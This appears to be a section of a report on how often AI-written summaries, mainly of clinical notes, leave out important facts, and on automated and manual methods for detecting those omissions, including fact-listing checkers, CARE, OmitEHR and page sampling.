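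In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each summarise the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits. Two emergency medicine residents compared every summary with its note and resolved their disagreements. They counted an omission when a summary left out something in the note that they thought relevant.

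| Share of summaries with | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An omission | 50% | 47% |
| Invented information | 64% | 42% |
| Information that was wrong or that the note contradicted | 36% | 10% |
| None of these | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 invented and distorted much less than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it left things out almost as often, possibly because its summaries were shorter (a median of 235 words, compared with about 370). Both models are obsolete, but their results show that a model can become more faithful without improving as much on omissions.

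The gap between 47% and 42% probably understates how much more common omissions were. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 inventions filled in one of the resulting blanks. That wouldn't happen with a complete note. If each of the 15 was the only invention in its summary, the share of summaries with an invention would fall from 42% to 27% without them.

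Most of the errors in GPT-4's summaries were minor. An emergency physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67, compared with 0.42 for inventions. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One was a stroke alert that staff had raised, and the other was the measured pressure in a patient's eye. The highest score was 6, for an invention that gave a stroke as the likely cause of a patient's symptoms when the diagnosis was migraine.

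*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found a much lower omission rate, 3.45%. This rate is per sentence rather than per summary, so it doesn't conflict with the 47% that Williams and colleagues found.

Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In their own study of three commercial scribes, 87 of the 177 notes with a confirmed error had a confirmed omission. They think their strict method probably missed some omissions. Omissions are hard to prove, and the models that reviewed the candidate errors confirmed 24.6% of the suspected inventions but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can nearly always argue that a short note didn't need the missing fact.

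Newer summarisers still leave out things that clinicians want. Lin and colleagues studied 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 24 had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. That count may be somewhat too high, because the clinicians saw only suspected omissions, each with an AI-written explanation of its context. The study included no decoys to test how readily the clinicians would accept a false omission.

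Human writers also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, and one reason was that it had not omitted important information.

### How many omissions people catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice planted omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the problem adequately. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one physician dealt with all four problems. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and factual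 errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third.

In Biro and colleagues' direct comparison, people were about equally bad at detecting omissions and inventions. This conflicts with the common belief that omissions are harder to detect, which Kahl and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both state but neither tested. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions may be harder only for automatic checkers, most of which did far worse on omissions than on errors in their tests.

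However, four flawed drafts are too few to establish that errors and omissions are equally hard to find. Even if two drafts had errors and two had omissions, each rate would rest on 40 decisions, and a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. Many of the physicians may also have barely checked, in which case they would have missed both kinds of problem even if one was harder to find. They sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, and 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy.

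Checking a draft reply to a patient also differs from checking a summary, because the doctor knows what a safe reply should contain. If the patient writes about chest pain and the draft doesn't mention urgent care, the doctor can see the gap without opening the record. A doctor reading a summary of an unfamiliar record has no such guide to what it should contain.

So the result undermines the assumption that a person who reviews AI text will reliably catch its errors and miss only its omissions. It doesn't affect the argument about what verdicts on a summary's claims can reveal.

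Bedi and colleagues gave clinicians a better chance of finding omissions. In the 38 reviews without flags, the clinicians had the source and were told to highlight important content missing from the summary. They found 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. The researchers didn't report a matching rate for unsupported claims, so the trial can't show whether omissions or unsupported claims are harder to find.

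Some of the missed half may be content that the clinicians considered unimportant. About half of the reviews probably concerned hospital records, in which GPT-5 labelled nearly half of the sentences as omissions, and few people would highlight that much. But disagreement probably doesn't explain all of the misses. When two other clinicians labelled every sentence in a sample of such records, their omission labels matched GPT-5's fairly well, with an F1 of 0.80. Someone labelling every sentence has to decide on each one, whereas someone scanning a record for gaps can pass over a sentence without judging it.

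### Reports, meetings and books

Omissions seem to be common in other fields too, but there is less evidence on whether readers notice them. The tests by CJR and the Australian regulator pointed to missing content, as did comments from the readers in *FABLES*, who could spot it because they had read the books. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, summaries of biomedical articles omitted 44% of source sentences, close to the rate for hospital records, though by the same generous standard.

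Omissions may be harder to notice in these fields than in medicine. A clinical note has familiar headings, and its readers are trained to expect certain facts under each. A council report or a set of public submissions usually has no standard list of contents, and people often ask for a summary because they don't know what the source says.

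## Methods for finding omissions

The obvious way to look for omissions is to give a model the source and the summary and ask whether anything is missing, but models have done badly at a much simpler version of this task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and the two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens. A short program could do this perfectly, but the best model's average F1 score was 71%.

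Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had added. On poems, their F1 scores were about 99.5% for added lines and 30% to 74% for deleted ones. On code, they were at least 86% for added lines and 29% to 36% for deleted ones. The added lines probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they came from Harry Potter and stand out in a poem even to a reader who never compares the two versions.

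The proposed explanation is that a deleted line, unlike an added one, leaves no tokens for the model to attend to. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its input as it writes. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 67% to 83%, and the other two models improved by 17 and 22 points. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker that shows where to look would make the task easier for anyone.

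The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. But a model that can compare two copies line by line may still fail on summaries, where the wording changes and most omissions are appropriate. Fu and colleagues warn that solving their test wouldn't show that a model can handle subtler omissions.

### Eight checkers on clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested subtler omissions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the method they recommend. They have published the test notes, the prompts and the checkers' verdicts.

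The test has 495 pairs of clinical notes. In each pair, one note is intact and the other has a single flaw. The flaw is a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Removing a fact was hard because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

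The researchers tested one GPT model as a checker in eight setups. The model checked for faithfulness alone or for both faithfulness and completeness, gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and ran once or eight times. The table shows how often the flawed version of a note scored worse than the intact version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Checker | Added or altered facts | Missing facts |
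|---|---|---|
| GPT model, eight set-ups | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Gemini model, two of the same set-ups | 0.95–0.96 | 0.55–0.68 |

In real use, there is no intact version of the same note to compare with. The two GPT set-ups that flagged the most notes with a missing fact flagged 40% and 42% of them, but they also flagged 32% of the intact notes.

Rewording the prompt made little difference. Composo's own faithfulness checker had an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it changed the result on missing facts from 0.52 to 0.51. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.56. Letting the model reason before answering helped more, raising one prompt's result from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. The near-chance results in the table are therefore partly due to the GPT model answering without reasoning first.

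Two studies outside medicine found something similar. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers from which researchers had removed some items. The largest open model restored more of the missing items than smaller ones, but mainly because it added more items of every kind, including about five wrong ones to each list that was already complete. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), models approved 78% to 99% of worked solutions with a required step deleted. This result is weaker evidence because the models had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer the missing step.

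### Listing the facts first

The method that worked better replaces the open question with many closed ones. For the flood report, it would go like this:

1. A model lists the facts that the report establishes, without seeing the summary.
2. A second pass drops duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how much each remaining fact matters.
3. For each fact, a model answers whether the summary contains it.
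4. Software flags the summary if any fact graded critical is absent.

| Fact in the report | Grade | In the three-sentence summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The Marsh Lane station failed on 3 February | critical | yes |
| Debris had blocked its intake | critical | no |
| Two other stations have uninspected intakes of the same kind | critical | no |
| Both pumps need replacing by 2028 | critical | yes |
| The committee met nine times | minor | no |

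The list gives the checker specific items to look for in the summary. One is the warning about the other stations, and the flag includes it, so a person can confirm the omission in a minute. The model must not see the summary in step 1, because it might then list mainly what the summary already covers.

On 131 pairs with a missing fact, a simpler version without grades gave the flawed note a worse score 79% of the time, compared with 53% to 65% for the best of the eight set-ups. Fox and colleagues also gave an ordinary checker the list but still asked it for one overall score. This produced only about a third of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from making the model give a verdict on each fact.

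How the software combines the verdicts also affects how many flawed notes it catches. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9%, a small difference because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the flawed ones. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same share of false alarms.

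On the full set, this rule caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A cheaper version puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which an automatic prompt-writing program wrote, including the instruction to list the facts first. The prompt worked well only when the model was allowed to reason. This version caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. It cost about 5 cents a note instead of 45, but it gives only a score, with anything below 10 counting as a flag, so the reader has to find the missing fact.

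These gains are modest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The first version would catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag 22 of the other 800. Of the notes it passed, 16% would still lack an important fact, compared with 20% of all the notes. With the single prompt, the figure would be 14%. Flagged notes are therefore worth checking, but there is almost no reassurance that the remaining notes are complete.

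The test may also overstate how well the method works, since the researchers built the notes by listing facts in much the same way. They respond that a separate fact-listing checker with different prompts was about as good at telling flawed notes from intact ones. The method and the best ordinary checker disagreed on ten notes. A physician who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the method on all ten, but the physician was one of the authors.

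Omissions were harder to detect in real notes from commercial AI scribes. The first version flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that nobody had confirmed. With a stricter cut-off, chosen using those same notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed error.

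Fact listing doesn't replace a faithfulness check, because it counts missing facts and an invented statement doesn't remove any from the summary. A coverage score based on the full method's verdicts picked out notes with added or altered facts only 66% of the time, worse than all eight ordinary set-ups.

The list is also a kind of summary, so it can have omissions too. If the model leaves the warning about the other stations out of the list in step 1, no later step will check for it. On 27 invented consultations, the model's lists included 646 of the 650 facts that the consultations' writers had written down. Consultations are short, though, so these tests don't show how complete a list would be for a 120-page report or a novel.

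### Deciding which facts matter

A complete list of omissions would include the nine meetings as well as the uninspected intakes, so any method needs a way to rank what it finds. Bedi and colleagues' *CARE*, described earlier for flagging unsupported sentences, uses GPT-5-mini to rate every source sentence five times for importance (essential, relevant or not relevant) and coverage (covered, partly covered or omitted). It then shows the reader each sentence whose average ratings pass thresholds for both importance and lack of coverage.

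The researchers set the importance and coverage thresholds using example documents with known omissions. They wanted 95% confidence that the system would leave at most 15% of a document's omissions unshown on average. The two thresholds have to be set together. When the researchers set the importance threshold alone and then added a coverage threshold, the system left between 19% and 50% of omissions unshown.

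With both set together, the system showed 89% to 92% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled, but this left a lot to read. The system showed just over a quarter of the sentences in short sources and 62% to 72% in long ones. In the longest hospital records, that was about 236 sentences out of 359. A better detector wouldn't help much there, because GPT-5 labelled about 219 of the 359 as omissions by its generous standard.

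The three clinicians in the trial highlighted 50.4% of omissions without the system's flags and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share with flags rises to 79.0% if it also includes omissions that the system flagged but the clinicians ignored.

Lin and colleagues instead learn importance from what clinicians have put in summaries before. Their system, *OmitEHR*, works in five steps:

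1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in past patients' records with the summary that a clinician wrote, and labels it as directly included, indirectly related or absent.
2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would draw on.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the record.
4. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of the top 100.
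5. The system shows the reader the sentences that the summary doesn't cover, with the highest-ranked first.

Labelling 5,000 hospital stays cost $678. After that, checking a summary cost $0.03 to $0.13 and took under 20 seconds. Having a language model rate every sentence cost about six times as much, and the cost grows with the length of the record.

Two clinicians reviewed 250 candidates, the system's ten highest-ranked for each summary. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of them, and both confirmed 28.4%. For a comparison system in which GPT-5-mini rated importance, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The comparison system resembled *CARE* but had no calibrated thresholds, so these results don't directly compare the first system with *CARE*.

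At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the candidates and both confirmed 28.4%, so they disagreed about half of the candidates that either of them confirmed. Individually, one confirmed 47% and the other 38%. They seem to have disagreed mostly about importance. Of the candidates that at least one clinician rejected, clinicians objected to 82% because the information was unimportant and to 37% because the summary already covered it. Better software can reduce the second kind of objection, but no ranking can satisfy two readers who want different things in the summary.

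The review also can't show how many omissions the system missed, because nobody read the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences. On average, the top 100 contained only 52% of the sentences labelled as included or related, and the system never checked the rest. Many of those may repeat something in the top 100, but some probably don't. The system also learns from past summaries, so if clinicians at a hospital rarely mention who looks after a patient at home, it will rank that information low even when it matters.

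### Sources without an archive of past summaries

A council that wants to check a summary of a flood report has no archive of thousands of similar reports with human-written summaries. It might have a few dozen reports with executive summaries, but a report on housing is little help in judging what matters about pumping stations. *CARE* needs fewer examples, at least 19 at the settings above, but they have to come from the same kind of document, and someone has to label the omissions in them. Bedi and colleagues found that thresholds from one kind of document were less reliable on another.

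The separation of importance from coverage does carry over. A model can check whether a summary mentions the uninspected intakes without having seen any earlier flood report. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes another way to check coverage without an archive. Software changes one fact in the source, for example by moving the deadline for the pumps from 2028 to 2035, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall sharply if the summary gives the 2028 deadline and barely change if it doesn't mention a deadline.

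On 80 matched pairs from meeting summaries, the method ranked an omitted fact as more likely to be missing than a covered one about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. But a person or program has to choose which facts to change, so the method can't detect the omission of a warning that wasn't chosen.

A model or a person then has to judge which facts are important. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) uses both. A model extracts possible key facts and reviews its own list, and four of the researchers decide on the facts it rejects. For the flood report, an officer who knows what the summary is for could make those decisions, and would read a list of doubtful facts instead of 120 pages. The officer would probably need to check the accepted facts too, since a general-purpose model has no information about whether the reader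 is responsible for the budget or for safety.

### What a person can do without special software

One procedure is to write down the questions that the summary must answer before reading it. A councillor might write:

- What failed, and why?
- Could it happen anywhere else?
- What does the committee want done, and at what cost?
- What was the committee unable to establish?

The councillor then looks for each answer in the summary. Its three sentences don't answer the second question, so the councillor turns to the report, where a search for "intake" or "other stations" would probably find the warning. The questions should be written before reading the summary because someone who has just read a smooth account of pumps and costs may not think to ask about other stations. Each unanswered question needs a search, since the report may not answer it either. The procedure will miss important points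 on subjects the councillor didn't think to ask about.

To find omissions they did not expect, a checker can pick pages of the source at random, note the most important point on each, and look for those points in the summary. Most will be absent for good reason, so the checker has to decide which ones the summary should have included.

The weakness is the sample size. If the checker reads 12 of the 120 pages and the warning is on only one page, the chance of reading that page is 10%. If the summary omits six important points, each on a different page, the chance of reading at least one rises to 48%. At 400 words a page, the 12 pages would take about 20 minutes to read and the full report about 3 hours and 20 minutes. As with samples of claims, this works better for judging a summariser over many documents than for showing that one summary omits nothing important. Someone checking a single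 summary would do better to start with places where authors tend to put important points, such as chapter conclusions, and then add a few random pages.

Researchers don't appear to have tested either procedure with people. The closest test of the first is in the study by Fox and colleagues, where a model wrote about 25 checklist items from the transcript of each consultation and answered them from the note. It flagged 68% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 51% of the intact ones. The councillor would instead write questions from knowledge of the job. A person's shorter list might raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more omissions.

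The nearest evidence for the second procedure comes from the trial by Bedi and colleagues, in which unaided clinicians had the whole source and still highlighted only about half of the labelled omissions. If a checker notices half of the omissions on the pages they read, the chance of finding the warning by reading 12 random pages falls from 10% to 5%. Writing down each page's main point before looking at the summary might improve on that, because the checker has to make a decision about every page. The checker could also compare these notes with a model's list of facts. If an important point in the notes isn't on the list, other points may be missing from it too.
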